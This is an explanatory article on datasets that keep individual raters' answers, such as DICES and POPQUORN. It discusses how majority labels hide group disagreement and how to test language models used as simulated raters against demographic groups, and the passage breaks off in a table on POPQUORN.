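# Datasets that keep individual raters' answers, as tests of how well simulated raters match demographic groups

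## Majority labels, individual ratings and simulated raters

Companies that run discussion sites, chatbots and email tools need to know which texts people find offensive, rude or unsafe. They ask people, called raters, to read items such as comments or chatbot replies and answer a fixed question about each one. Developers use the answers to train and test software that judges new items. Increasingly, they put the question to a language model (a program that is trained on a great deal of text and answers written requests) and use its answer in place of a person's.

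Language models' answers may resemble the judgments of some people more than others. Most datasets are poorly suited to testing this because they keep only one merged label per item. A smaller number keep each rater's answers and demographic details, and researchers have begun to use them to test how well language models match particular demographic groups.

### From ratings to a label

Raters answer short questions. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, showed each rater 50 Reddit comments and asked how offensive each one was, from 1 ("Not offensive at all") to 5 ("Very offensive"). Their dataset, POPQUORN, also holds ratings of how polite workplace emails are, again from 1 to 5. For DICES, a dataset of conversations between people and a chatbot, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked more questions to assess safety, including whether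 a conversation could help someone do serious harm, whether it incited hatred and whether it contained misinformation. Raters could answer "No", "Yes" or "Unsure", and a single "Yes" made that rater's overall verdict count as unsafe.

People disagree about such things, so developers usually collect several ratings of each item, typically three to five according to Aroyo and colleagues. Developers then merge the ratings into a single value per item. Most often they use the answer that most raters chose, called the majority label. With a numerical scale, they may take the average instead.

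A majority vote gives each comment the single label needed to train software that sorts comments into two categories, and it can cancel out individual raters' mistakes. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, had crowd workers judge whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants, and merged the answers by majority vote. An expert then judged 120 of the comments without seeing the workers' answers. The expert matched the majority label on 88.3% of them, and agreed with individual workers more than the workers agreed with one another. At least some of the workers' disagreement therefore looks like error that the vote removed.

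A majority vote discards the size of the minority, who was in it, and any pattern in a rater's answers across items. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) points out that majority voting treats a rater's answers to different items as unrelated, though they are often related. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021), by the same three researchers, compared raters with the majority label on eight tasks from three datasets. On many of the tasks, a sizeable share of raters agreed poorly with the majority label, with agreement scores between 0 and 0.4.

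The raters outvoted by a majority are not always a random few. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) observe that when a comment may insult a particular group, members of that group often see it differently from most raters. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) review 346 papers on how researchers collect and merge ratings, and criticise the habit of treating disagreement as noise. They favour perspectivism, the view that disagreement between raters can carry information and should be kept.

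### A label that one group rejects

In an invented example of how the loss happens, ten people judge whether a comment that makes fun of farmers is offensive. Seven live in a city and three in the countryside.

| Raters | Offensive | Not offensive |
|---|---|---|
| City (7) | 1 | 6 |
| Countryside (3) | 3 | 0 |
| All (10) | 4 | 6 |

The majority label is "not offensive", but every rural rater rated the comment offensive. In a dataset that keeps only majority labels, this comment has the same label as one that no rater found offensive.

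Publishing the vote count would help, but it would not show how each group voted. Suppose a second comment also splits the panel six to four, but this time three city raters and one rural rater call it offensive. Most raters in each group now agree with the label. The two comments have the same vote count, so readers would need to know where the raters on each side live to tell them apart.

Averages have the same defect. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, give a real example, a Reddit comment that four men and four women rated for offensiveness. On the five-point scale the men gave it 2, 2, 3 and 3. The women gave it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, although two of the women saw nothing offensive in the comment and another put it at the top of the scale. (Four people a side cannot show that men and women in general differ over this comment. The example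 shows only what an average can conceal.)

### Datasets that keep every answer

A disaggregated dataset keeps each rater's answer to each item, with a rater identifier and often some demographic details. Its basic unit is one person's judgment of one item. Three rows for the invented panel might look like this:

| Item | Rater | Home | Age | Gender | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | R02 | City | 34 | Woman | Not offensive |
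| Comment 1 | R09 | Countryside | 51 | Man | Offensive |
| Comment 2 | R09 | Countryside | 51 | Man | Not offensive |

The identifier links the second row to the third, so an analyst can see whether R09 objects to everything or only to jokes about farmers. The demographic columns let the analyst compute a separate majority for rural raters. The analyst can still compute the ordinary majority label from the rows, but that label alone would not be enough to recover the individual ratings.

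Each row in DICES holds the rater's identifier, gender, age group and race or ethnicity, the text of the conversation, and the rater's answer to every safety question. In the smaller of the dataset's two parts, 123 raters each judged all 350 conversations, which makes 43,050 rows.

Datasets differ in what they record about raters. A table in the survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists sex, age, race and education for POPQUORN. For Measuring Hate Speech it adds sexuality, income and political ideology, and for a set of toxicity ratings it includes religion and whether the rater is a parent. Other datasets release individual answers without any information about the raters. ChaosNLI, a set of judgments about whether one sentence follows from another, has 100 answers per item but no rater identifiers, so it can show how much people disagree but not who gave which answer.

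### Language models in place of raters

A simulated rater is a language model whose answers stand in for those of a human rater or a group of raters. The main attraction is price. Hakimi and colleagues paid $28 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to label all 25,974 comments in their pool, or about a tenth of a cent per label. Human labels for 5,000 of those comments cost $416, or about 8.3 US cents each. They also mention that using a model spares people from reading abusive comments.

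The saving depends on the model. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates that running a model on one's own hardware costs at most a quarter of a cent per example. Its estimate for GPT-5.2 Pro is about 36 cents, not far below the £0.41 that three crowd ratings of an example cost in the same study.

The other reason to use models as raters is speed. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares people and models at working out whether "they" means one person or several. People needed one to two hours per 100 examples, and they can work only about eight hours a day. A model takes seconds to minutes per item and runs around the clock, so a company can have it judge far more text than any panel of people could read. Meta had replaced roughly half of its human moderation requests with language models and planned to pass 90% for some kinds of content, according to The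 Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which draws on the Financial Times. Employees complained that the models still removed harmless posts.

Developers make simulated raters in three ways.

**A plain prompt** contains the same question, text and answer options that a person would see, and names no group. The developer can take a single answer from the model or read off the probability it assigns to each option. Occhipinti and colleagues do the latter with five lettered options, which yields a spread of answers comparable to that of a group of people. A prompt that names no group can still produce answers closer to one group's than another's.

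In **demographic prompting**, the developer tells the model to answer as a person with stated attributes, such as age, race or gender. In one prompt from *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026), the model must judge a post "on behalf of a specific annotator" whose attributes are listed. One version also has the model reason about whether the rater's group tends to read the post differently from a broad pool of people. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) describes a variant in which the model estimates how a group would judge the item on average, instead of answering as a person.

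One way to build a simulated rater is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task, in this case items with the ratings that people gave them. A model trained on majority labels learns the merged view, from which minority answers have already been removed. To learn to give different answers for different people, it needs individual ratings and some information about each rater. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* compares the two approaches using BERT, a small and older language model. Fleisig and colleagues trained a model to predict each rater's score and which group a text might target, then combined the two predictions to estimate how members of that group would rate the text.

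### A good score that conceals a bad one

Before relying on a simulated rater, developers usually compare its answers with the majority label from human raters, which tends to show higher agreement than comparing them with each person's answers. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models generally agreed more closely with the label chosen by at least two of three people than with the people individually. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.08 higher on average. The models' answers were the same in both comparisons, but voting had removed some of the variation between individuals, which no model could have matched.

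The problem is more serious when raters disagree along group lines. Suppose the same invented panel of seven city raters and three rural raters judges whether each of 100 comments is offensive. All ten agree on 70 of the comments. On the other 30, all about country life, the seven city raters give one answer and the three rural raters give the opposite. Two simulated raters are then tested on the same comments. Each gets five of the 70 comments the panel agreed on wrong. On the 30 disputed comments, one always gives the city answer and the other always gives the rural answer.

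| Agreement with | Model with city answers | Model with rural answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 95% | 65% |
| All 1,000 ratings pooled | 86% | 74% |
| City raters | 95% | 65% |
| Rural raters | 65% | 95% |

The model with city answers does extremely well when judged by the majority label. Pooling all the individual ratings lowers its score only to 86%, because seven of every ten ratings come from the city. Only the last row shows how poorly it matches rural raters, and even the 65% there overstates the match, because it comes entirely from comments on which nobody disagreed. On the 30 comments where the groups disagree, the model never gives the rural answer. The other model reproduces the rural raters' answers almost perfectly, but a developer who looked only at the top row would reject it.

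Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) found the same thing in *AltRA-Test*, using simulations of their test for replacing human raters. The test replaces one human rating per item with the model's, and the model passes if agreement on the panel falls by no more than a set margin. In simulated pools with a larger and a smaller group, a model that followed the larger group passed at high rates. A model that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool, even if it made fewer random errors than the human raters.

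Omar and colleagues also ran the test on 300 of the 350 conversations in the smaller part of DICES. Four language models passed when all 123 raters were pooled, but only Google's Gemma-3-12B passed in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. The other three, including Gemini-3.1 Pro, failed among the 22 Latinx raters, and one of them also failed in two other groups.

The failures were narrow, and a model that had to pass 13 tests could have failed one by chance. The three failures in one group are also not independent findings, because all three models were compared with the same 22 people. Still, the pooled test had not shown a problem, and nobody could have looked for one in this group if DICES had not recorded its raters' ethnicity. DICES has no column for religion, so a similar failure among Muslim raters, for example, would have gone unnoticed.

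## The argument for keeping every rater's answer

The argument for datasets like DICES is older than simulated raters. Perspectivists first made it about any software that learns from human judgments. It has four steps:

1. Raters disagree in patterns, and not just at random.
2. Some of this disagreement comes from different views of the item and not from mistakes.
3. Merging the answers removes the views of small groups more often than those of large ones.
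4. Datasets should therefore keep individual answers, and developers should test models against them.

Researchers can check the claims about disagreement and merging answers against data. Whether to keep every rater's answer also depends on whose views should count, which researchers can't settle by measurement.

### How the argument developed

In 2015 Lora Aroyo, later the first author of DICES, and Chris Welty published a list of seven myths about how people label data. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) picks out two of these myths, that every item has one correct interpretation and that disagreement is bad.

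In 2021, *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, by Basile, Fell and colleagues, argued against testing a model against a single "ground truth" label per item. Several answers are often correct, it argued, and even when only one is, raters disagree so often that it is hard to know which label to use. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, published the same year, measured whose answers the majority label overrides. It urged developers to release every rater's answers, along with demographic details where they could do so responsibly.

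According to *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024), Barbara Plank noted in 2022 that most perspectivist papers still tested their models against merged labels.

Cabitza and colleagues distinguish weak from strong perspectivism. In the weak form, researchers collect many answers per item, ideally from varied raters, but may still merge them into one label. In the strong form, they keep all the answers through training or testing. A hospital that asks five radiologists about each scan and records the majority diagnosis is weakly perspectivist. It would be strongly perspectivist if it kept all five diagnoses and tested its software against them. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) defines the weak form slightly differently, as collecting and analysing individual answers without using them to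 train or test models.

To check a simulated rater against a particular group, researchers need the individual raters' answers. A more varied panel may produce a better majority label, but that label does not show how the Black women on the panel, for example, answered.

Cabitza and colleagues list several drawbacks to keeping every rater's answer: extra raters cost money, standard training methods require one label per item, and a model is difficult to test without a single correct answer. They suggest using at least 12 raters for a yes-or-no question, rather than the usual three to five.

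### Whose answers a vote removes

A vote always removes the answer with fewer supporters. Perspectivists make the further claim that some people lose much more often than others.

Majority voting could hide a smaller group's view. If 30% of the available raters belong to a group whose members all find a comment offensive, and nobody else does, the group would have a majority on only 16% of randomly chosen five-person panels. A group that makes up 10% of raters would have a majority on fewer than 1% of panels, although at least one of its members would sit on 41% of them.

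Real groups are never this united, so researchers have to measure the effect. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels* measured each rater's agreement with the majority label using Cohen's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance. In one dataset, 82 raters marked the emotions in short texts. For disgust, 27 of them had a kappa below 0.3, while for joy, most raters' agreement with the majority label was about the same. In another dataset, where raters judged whether texts were positive or negative, about a third of the 1,481 raters agreed poorly with the majority label.

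Some of those raters may have been careless, so the authors also compared groups in the second dataset. White raters had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black raters 0.37, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). Differences between men and women, and between conservatives, moderates and liberals, were not significant. The authors left out groups with fewer than 50 raters, such as Middle Eastern raters, of whom there were only two, so the comparison doesn't cover the groups that a vote might override most.

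The racial gap is weak evidence that majority labels fit one race worse than another. It is small compared with the variation within each group, where the standard deviation was about 0.26. The reported statistics also imply about 2,390 observations, more than the number of raters in the dataset. If the analysis counted some raters more than once, the p-value is too low. The study gives much stronger evidence that majority labels fit some individuals badly.

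How much minority opinion a majority label loses also depends on the item. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024) examined two datasets about sexism and found that majority labels captured raters' opinions well when the sexism was clear.

### Asking for an opinion or applying a rule

Raters can disagree because they hold different opinions or because they understand a rule differently. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) recommend that developers decide in advance between descriptive annotation, which invites each rater's own view, and prescriptive annotation, which has every rater apply the same fixed rule. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive ratings, while a social media company that wants software to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

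In an experiment to show the difference, 60 crowd workers in the UK judged the same 200 Twitter posts. The workers were divided at random into three groups, each with ten men and ten women. One group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. Another used detailed guidelines to say whether it met the criteria for hate speech. The last group answered the same question as the second, but with only a one-sentence definition.

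| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

(Fleiss' kappa also corrects for chance. Agreement of 74% gives a kappa of only 0.20 because most of the answers were the same, so raters would often have agreed by luck.)

Raters given detailed guidelines agreed far more than those asked for their opinions, though only the group with guidelines was also told to set personal feelings aside. A short definition did not have this effect. Raters who were given it disagreed over much the same posts as those who gave their opinions, which suggests that they were using their own judgment too. Röttger and colleagues had chosen posts on which three earlier raters had split two to one, so people would probably agree more about ordinary posts.

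Only descriptive ratings can show whether a simulated rater matches a group's views. If women and men gave different answers under detailed guidelines, they must have read or applied the guidelines differently, and the developer would want to correct that. They could also give the same answers and still disagree about what is hateful. Matching the women's answers in such a dataset would therefore show that a model can follow the guidelines, but would show little about what women think.

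People even judge the same facts differently when a rule is involved. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which raters were less willing to say that something broke a rule, such as a dress code, than to say that it had the features the rule prohibited.

Many datasets mix the two approaches. Röttger and his co-authors reviewed 11 English datasets about abusive language and could not clearly assign two of them to either approach. Guidelines never cover every case, so raters' personal views also affect prescriptive ratings. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters record which guideline they applied to each item. A developer could then see whether two raters disagreed because they had applied different guidelines.

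### Telling a mistake from a different view

Because descriptive ratings have no official answer, a careless answer looks the same as a dissenting one. Cabitza and colleagues list telling the two apart as one of the field's open problems.

Developers often judge the quality of ratings by how much raters agree, and remove the raters who disagree most. Munir and colleagues object that this measure rewards developers for removing dissenters. A rater who disagrees with the rest may be careless, or may be the only one who recognises an insult aimed at their community.

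Carelessness and indecision are common enough to matter. *Consistency is Key* (2025) reports that raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Two people with identical views who were each this inconsistent would also disagree with each other about a quarter of the time. Some of the inconsistency may come from items that are hard to judge rather than from carelessness, but it still does not reflect a stable difference of view.

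Errors can make a difference between groups look smaller. Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of another find a comment offensive, and that a quarter of the raters in each group answer at random. The measured figures become 57.5% and 42.5%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 15.

Errors can also make groups seem to disagree when they do not. Suppose 10% of each group finds a comment offensive, but a quarter of the raters in one group answer yes or no at random. That group's figure rises to 20%. Before concluding that the groups hold different views, an analyst therefore needs evidence that both answered with similar care.

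Fleisig and colleagues collect several checks that do not depend on agreement with other raters. A developer can:

- repeat an item later and see whether the rater gives the same answer;
- include a few items so clear that no attentive person could disagree about them;
- look for implausibly fast answers;
- compare a rater's answers to closely related questions.

These checks catch people who click at random, and building DICES also meant deciding which raters' work was too poor to use. The checks are worse at catching someone who misunderstands the question but answers consistently, because such a rater works at a normal speed, repeats the same answers and may well pass the clear items.

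### Right answers and single decisions

Another objection is that some questions have right answers. A patient either has Parkinson's disease or does not, and an incorrect diagnosis is a mistake rather than a different perspective. Perspectivists can accept this and still keep the individual answers, because experts disagree about such questions too. Cabitza and colleagues describe a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images, and none agreed with the majority diagnosis on more than 89% of the images. The individual diagnoses show which images were difficult, and so where the majority diagnosis is least reliable, but they do not show that every diagnosis was equally good.

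Most questions have some acceptable answers and some unacceptable ones. In an example from Fleisig and colleagues, people might reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". Unreasonable answers are much harder to identify for hate speech, and researchers often leave the limits unstated, which Fleisig and colleagues criticise perspectivists for doing. A researcher who keeps every answer without taking a position on the limits is still making a choice, and nobody else can see or challenge it.

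A product often has to make one decision even when its users disagree. For example, a site must either remove a comment or leave it up. This is a good reason to merge raters' answers at some point, but the developer can do so at the end, after looking at who disagreed. A majority vote gives every rater equal weight by default, which may be right when a community sets its own rules but wrong when a few raters have medical training or belong to the group that a comment insults. With the individual answers, a developer can choose the weights and other people can check that choice.

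Developers would still have to choose even if each user had a personal version of the model. A personalised model might, for example, support misinformation that its user already believes. Fleisig and her co-authors also warn about the burden on people from minorities who supply the extra ratings, and the risk to their privacy. These raters get little in return for their effort if a developer then uses only the majority label.

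### Workshops and competitions

Perspectivism now has a regular natural language processing (NLP) workshop, NLPerspectives, which met for the fifth time in May 2026. The 18 papers listed for that meeting include one on how well language models cover the range of views on Serbian politics and another on how labels suggested by a model affect raters' own judgments.

Frenda and colleagues surveyed 37 publications, nearly all from 2020 or later. More than half of the datasets they analysed were about hate speech and other undesirable language. Methods for testing models against several perspectives were among the least developed parts of the field. Only seven of the 21 datasets in their main table had any information about the raters, and some of those had only a single attribute, such as gender or religious belief. The other 14, like ChaosNLI, cannot be used to test whether a model matches a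 demographic group.

A series of competitions called Learning with Disagreements has tried to improve the testing. The first, in 2021, included only one subjective task, judging humour. The second, described in *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), used only subjective tasks. In the third, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), 15 teams submitted predictions for four datasets. This time the organisers asked teams to predict both the spread of answers to each item and each rater's own answer. A system can get the spread right while matching the answers to the wrong people, so only the individual predictions show whether it can tell which rater gave which answer.

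For questions with fixed categories, the organisers scored individual predictions by the error rate, which for a yes-or-no question is the share of answers that the system got wrong. For ratings on a scale, they used the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings, as a fraction of the scale's range:

score for one item = (|t₁ − p₁| + … + |tₐ − pₐ|) / (a × s)

Here t is a rater's actual rating, p is the predicted one, a is the number of raters and s is the range of the scale. In one item, Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "hi". Four raters scored the reply 1, 3, 1 and 2 for sarcasm, on a scale from 1 to 6. A system that predicted 1 for every rater would be wrong by 0, 2, 0 and 1 points. Dividing the total error of 3 by the number of raters times the range (4 × 5) gives 0.15. The final score is the average over all items, and lower is better.

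| Task | Raters in dataset | Best system | Always the commonest answer | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm (scale) | 872 | 0.156 | 0.239 | 0.352 |
| Irony (yes or no) | 506 | 0.289 | 0.316 | 0.499 |
| Whether two questions mean the same (scale) | 4 | 0.080 | 0.362 | 0.367 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (categories) | 4 | 0.124 | 0.345 | 0.497 |

The best systems did very well on the two datasets with only four raters, where they had many answers from each person and could use the raters' written explanations. On the irony task, which had 506 raters, the best system got 28.9% of answers wrong, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most common answer. No other team did significantly better than this baseline.

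The winning team gave a language model as many of a rater's past answers as possible before asking it to predict the next one. These examples greatly improved its predictions, while demographic details made almost no difference. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the second-place system, which also used past answers, ten for each rater.

If disagreement were only random noise, a rater's past answers would not help predict the next one, so the result supports the first step of the perspectivist argument, that raters disagree in patterns. It supports the second step less, because a rater who always clicks the same button is also easy to predict.

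The scores have two limits as a measure of how well simulated raters match demographic groups. Like pooled agreement, they average over all raters, so they can hide a poor match with a small group. Every rater in the test also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test predictions for new people, which a simulated rater must make to stand in for a demographic group.

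## How DICES and POPQUORN were built

People who build a disaggregated dataset can collect only a limited number of ratings, which they can distribute in two ways. In a crossed design, every rater rates every item, so each item gets many ratings but the dataset has few items. In a sparse design, each rater rates only some of the items, which lets the dataset cover many more items but leaves each with only a few ratings from any one group.

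DICES-350, the smaller part of DICES, has a crossed design, in which 123 raters each judged the same 350 conversations. POPQUORN has a sparse design. In its offensiveness task, each rater saw 50 of 1,500 comments, and each comment received 8.7 ratings on average. At that rate, the 43,050 rows of DICES-350 would have covered almost 5,000 items. The crossed design makes it easier to compare two raters, because any two have all 350 conversations in common, whereas two raters in POPQUORN's offensiveness task share fewer than two comments on average.

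### Conversations meant to provoke

DICES draws on a collection of about 8,000 conversations in which people were told to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe or undesirable answer in at most five turns. Raters saw the whole conversation but assessed the safety of the chatbot's last reply.

For DICES-350, Aroyo and colleagues chose equal numbers of conversations that had earlier been labeled "safe" and "unsafe". About 22% of the conversations concern race, 14% politics and 10% gender. Experts at Google rated more than 40% of the conversations benign and divided the rest about evenly among debatable, moderate and extreme harm. Few people talk to chatbots like this, so the ratings show how groups judge difficult conversations, not everyday ones.

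*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), a second paper by the same eight researchers, analyses the ratings. It describes a conversation in which the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of 104 raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure, so the majority label is "unsafe". But only 36% of White raters (9 of 25) chose that label, compared with 70% of Black raters (16 of 23).

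All 104 people judged the same reply, so the difference can't come from one group having seen worse conversations. But the researchers picked this conversation to illustrate disagreement, so the typical gap is probably smaller.

### One "yes" among many questions

Raters first said whether they could understand the conversation. They then answered 16 safety questions: eight about harmful content, such as obscenity, personal information or medical advice; four about unfair bias; one about misinformation; one about politics; and two about company policy, such as whether the chatbot had endorsed a product. Three of these five groups also had an "other" option, so raters could object on 19 grounds in total.

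A rater's overall verdict was "unsafe" if any answer was "Yes", "unsure" if there was no "Yes" but at least one "Unsure", and "safe" otherwise. Among the 104 raters whose work passed the quality checks, just over 60% of verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

The rule counts two raters as agreeing even if one objects to a reply's politics and the other to its swearing. It also magnifies small differences in how readily people answer "Yes". A rater who answered "Yes" by mistake 1% of the time would mark about 17% of harmless conversations as unsafe, and a 2% error rate would raise that to about 32%. One group could therefore look much more cautious than another because its members have a slightly lower threshold on every question. Analysts can check for this because the dataset keeps the answer to each question.

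### The 123 raters and the 19 removals

Aroyo and colleagues had planned to recruit 120 raters in the US, ten for each combination of three age groups (Generation Z, millennials, and Generation X or older) and four racial or ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Latinx and White). Raters described themselves in a survey after they finished rating.

The recruited raters were unevenly spread across the grid. The plan implied 40 raters in each age group, but 56 of the 123 belonged to Generation Z and only 31 to Generation X or older. Sixteen were multiracial, a group which the original grid did not include.

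The researchers then removed 19 raters for poor work. The paper gives counts by race before and after the removals but not for the 19, so the "Removed" column here is the difference between the two counts.

| Race or ethnicity | Planned | Recruited | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 30 | 26 | 5 | 21 |
| Black | 30 | 29 | 6 | 23 |
| Latinx | 30 | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| White | 30 | 30 | 5 | 25 |
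| Multiracial | 0 | 16 | 3 | 13 |
| Total | 120 | 123 | 19 | 104 |

The rate of removal was similar in every racial group except Latinx raters, who lost nobody. With groups this small, random removals would often produce differences as large as these. But the researchers removed 14 of 61 men and only 5 of 62 women, and removing 19 people at random would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. The final pool has 57 women and 47 men. Only 27 of them are from Generation X or older, an average of about five per racial group.

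To find poor work, the researchers looked for people who had rated very quickly or had given every conversation the same label. They calculated how often each rater took less than a half, a third and a quarter of the median time for a conversation, which was 120 seconds. At the median pace, rating all 350 conversations would have taken almost 12 hours.

Homan and colleagues add another warning sign, an unusually high rate of disagreement with other raters. The researchers inspected every suspicious rater's answers by hand before removing anyone. But they do not report how many of the 19 came under suspicion for disagreeing, so readers can't tell whether the checks removed some sincere dissenters. Aroyo and colleagues say that separating sincere disagreement from error needs more work.

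The downloadable file still contains all 123 raters, including the 19 whom the researchers removed. Its entry in the catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists 43,050 rows, or 350 for each rater, and no column that marks the 19. Two research teams can therefore get different results for the same group, depending on whether they exclude those raters. For example, if the six Black raters among the 19 had all called the lynching-tree conversation safe, including them would lower the share of Black raters who found it unsafe from 70% to 55%.

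None of the 19 was Latinx, so this choice does not affect the failures that Omar and colleagues found among the 22 Latinx raters.

### Experts against the crowd

Every conversation in DICES-350 also has a safety verdict from one of Google's in-house experts, which a panel of five experts then checked. These experts oversee safety testing and write the guidelines that raters follow. The expert verdict differed from the raters' majority verdict on 34% of the conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe" on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%.

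Majority voting may account for part of this difference, since a conversation that 40 of 104 raters called unsafe could still be labeled "safe". The experts may also have applied a stricter policy or noticed problems that the raters missed. We can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right, but a developer has to choose whether to compare simulated raters with the experts or with the majority. A simulated rater that agreed perfectly with the experts would match the majority label on only 66% of the conversations.

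Some groups also agreed with each other more than others did, though the ranking depends on the measure. White raters agreed most and multiracial raters least when agreement was measured by the share of raters who gave the most popular answer, but Latinx raters agreed most on a measure that corrects for chance.

### DICES-990

Aroyo and colleagues built the larger part of DICES, which has 990 conversations, to compare countries. They recruited 173 raters, 93 in India and 80 in the US, and later judged 13 of them unreliable. Each conversation has 60 to 70 ratings on 24 safety questions. Each rater judged only some of the conversations, but the average was more than 400, which makes the design much denser than POPQUORN's.

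Homan and colleagues explain that raters judged the 990 conversations in two phases. In the first, the ratio of Indian to American raters varied by conversation. In the second, mostly new raters judged the same conversations, with equal numbers from each country. DICES-350 was the third phase.

DICES-990 has about 30 ratings per conversation from each country, but it is much less useful for comparing races. It has only 11 Black raters, so an average conversation has four or five ratings from Black people. The racial categories are also unreliable. Aroyo and colleagues list 66 multiracial raters in DICES-990, while Homan and colleagues count 11 multiracial raters across all three phases, along with 44 people who did not report a race. The figure of 66 probably includes many of those 44. Ages are also missing for 56 of the 173 raters.

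Experts rated the severity and topic of 400 of the 990 conversations, but gave none of them a safety verdict. Analysts can therefore compare the crowd's verdict with an expert's only in DICES-350.

### What the Homan models found

A simple comparison of averages would treat one rater's 350 answers as 350 independent pieces of evidence. In fact, a cautious person tends to be cautious throughout. Homan and colleagues allowed for this with multilevel models, which estimate a personal leaning for each rater and a level of risk for each conversation:

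tendency to answer "unsafe" = α + rater's leaning + conversation's risk + β₁X₁ + … + βₖXₖ + error

Here α is a baseline. Each X is 1 if the rater belongs to a particular group and 0 if not, and its β is the difference that belonging to the group makes. Two cut-off points on this scale divide "safe" from "unsure" and "unsure" from "unsafe".

The models are Bayesian, so they start with a loose assumption about each β and update it with the ratings to get a range of plausible values. If the model is right, a 95% credible interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value.

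After removing unreliable raters, the researchers fitted the models to 101,286 verdicts from 252 raters across both parts of DICES. They were most interested in intersectional groups, such as Black women, which combine two or more attributes, so they added terms that let the effects of gender, age and education differ between racial groups.

Age had the clearest effect. Younger raters called more conversations unsafe on average, and the direction of this effect was almost certain under the model. But some conversations showed the opposite pattern. In the lynching-tree example, 67% of the oldest group chose "unsafe", compared with 55% of Generation Z.

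Gender seemed to work differently in different racial groups. Among White raters, women were somewhat more likely than men to call a conversation unsafe, but among East Asian raters they were less likely. The model's estimated probability that the gender gap differed between these two groups was 99%. South Asian women seemed especially likely to object, but the evidence was weaker. The probability of a different gender gap was 94%, and the credible interval included zero difference.

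The direction of an effect and the predicted percentages are safer to rely on than the odds ratios in Homan and colleagues' paper. Converting their estimates into odds ratios is not strictly valid for the type of model they used (a probit). In addition, one estimate compares the gender gap among East Asian raters with the gap among White raters. It does not directly compare East Asian women with White men, although Homan and colleagues use it to say that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call conversations unsafe.

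The paper concludes that race affects safety ratings only in combination with other factors, but results from its simpler model, which leaves out such combinations, suggest otherwise. In that model, South Asian and Indigenous raters were more likely than White raters to object, East Asian raters were less likely, and all three credible intervals excluded zero difference. In the more complex model, the basic race terms describe only one kind of rater, such as men with a college degree in the first phase, so small values there do not show that race has little effect on its own.

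Race also overlaps with country. Most of the 46 South Asian raters probably lived in India, but none of the models includes a term for where raters lived. The predicted chance of an "unsafe" verdict rose from 11% in the first phase to 63% in the third for South Asian raters, and from 7% to 13% for White raters. The third phase had more dangerous conversations, so South Asian raters may have been more sensitive to danger. But all the raters in that phase lived in the US, so the two South Asian figures may also compare people living in different countries.

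The researchers suspected that raters of colour reacted more strongly to severe content, so they looked again at the conversations that experts had rated for severity. Only Indigenous raters showed a clear effect. Their predicted chance of rating a conversation "unsafe" was 20% for benign conversations and 53% for extreme ones, while for White raters the difference was only 11 percentage points. The evidence for South Asian and Latinx raters was weaker, and Black and East Asian raters reacted much like White raters.

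Only ten raters were Indigenous, a category that combined American Indians, Alaska Natives, Mexican Indigenous people, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. The paper also reports that Indigenous raters without a college education were three times as likely as White raters to object, but the credible interval runs from 0.8 to 15.7 times. The sample is too small to establish this difference, though a larger study could test it.

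The models give good evidence that people differ in how cautious they are and that these differences are related to age. The evidence about intersectional groups is weaker, because Homan and colleagues tried several models, formed some of their hypotheses after seeing the results, and found that the terms for combined attributes barely improved the predictions.

### POPQUORN's four tasks

Pei and Jurgens wanted to know whether raters' backgrounds affect their answers across different kinds of language task. They recruited 1,484 people through Prolific, a website that finds study participants, and paid them $12 an hour. Prolific supplied samples that matched the US population by sex, age and race.

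| Task | Raters | Items | Answers | Answers per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate how offensive a Reddit comment is | 262 | 1,500 | 13,036 | 8.7 |
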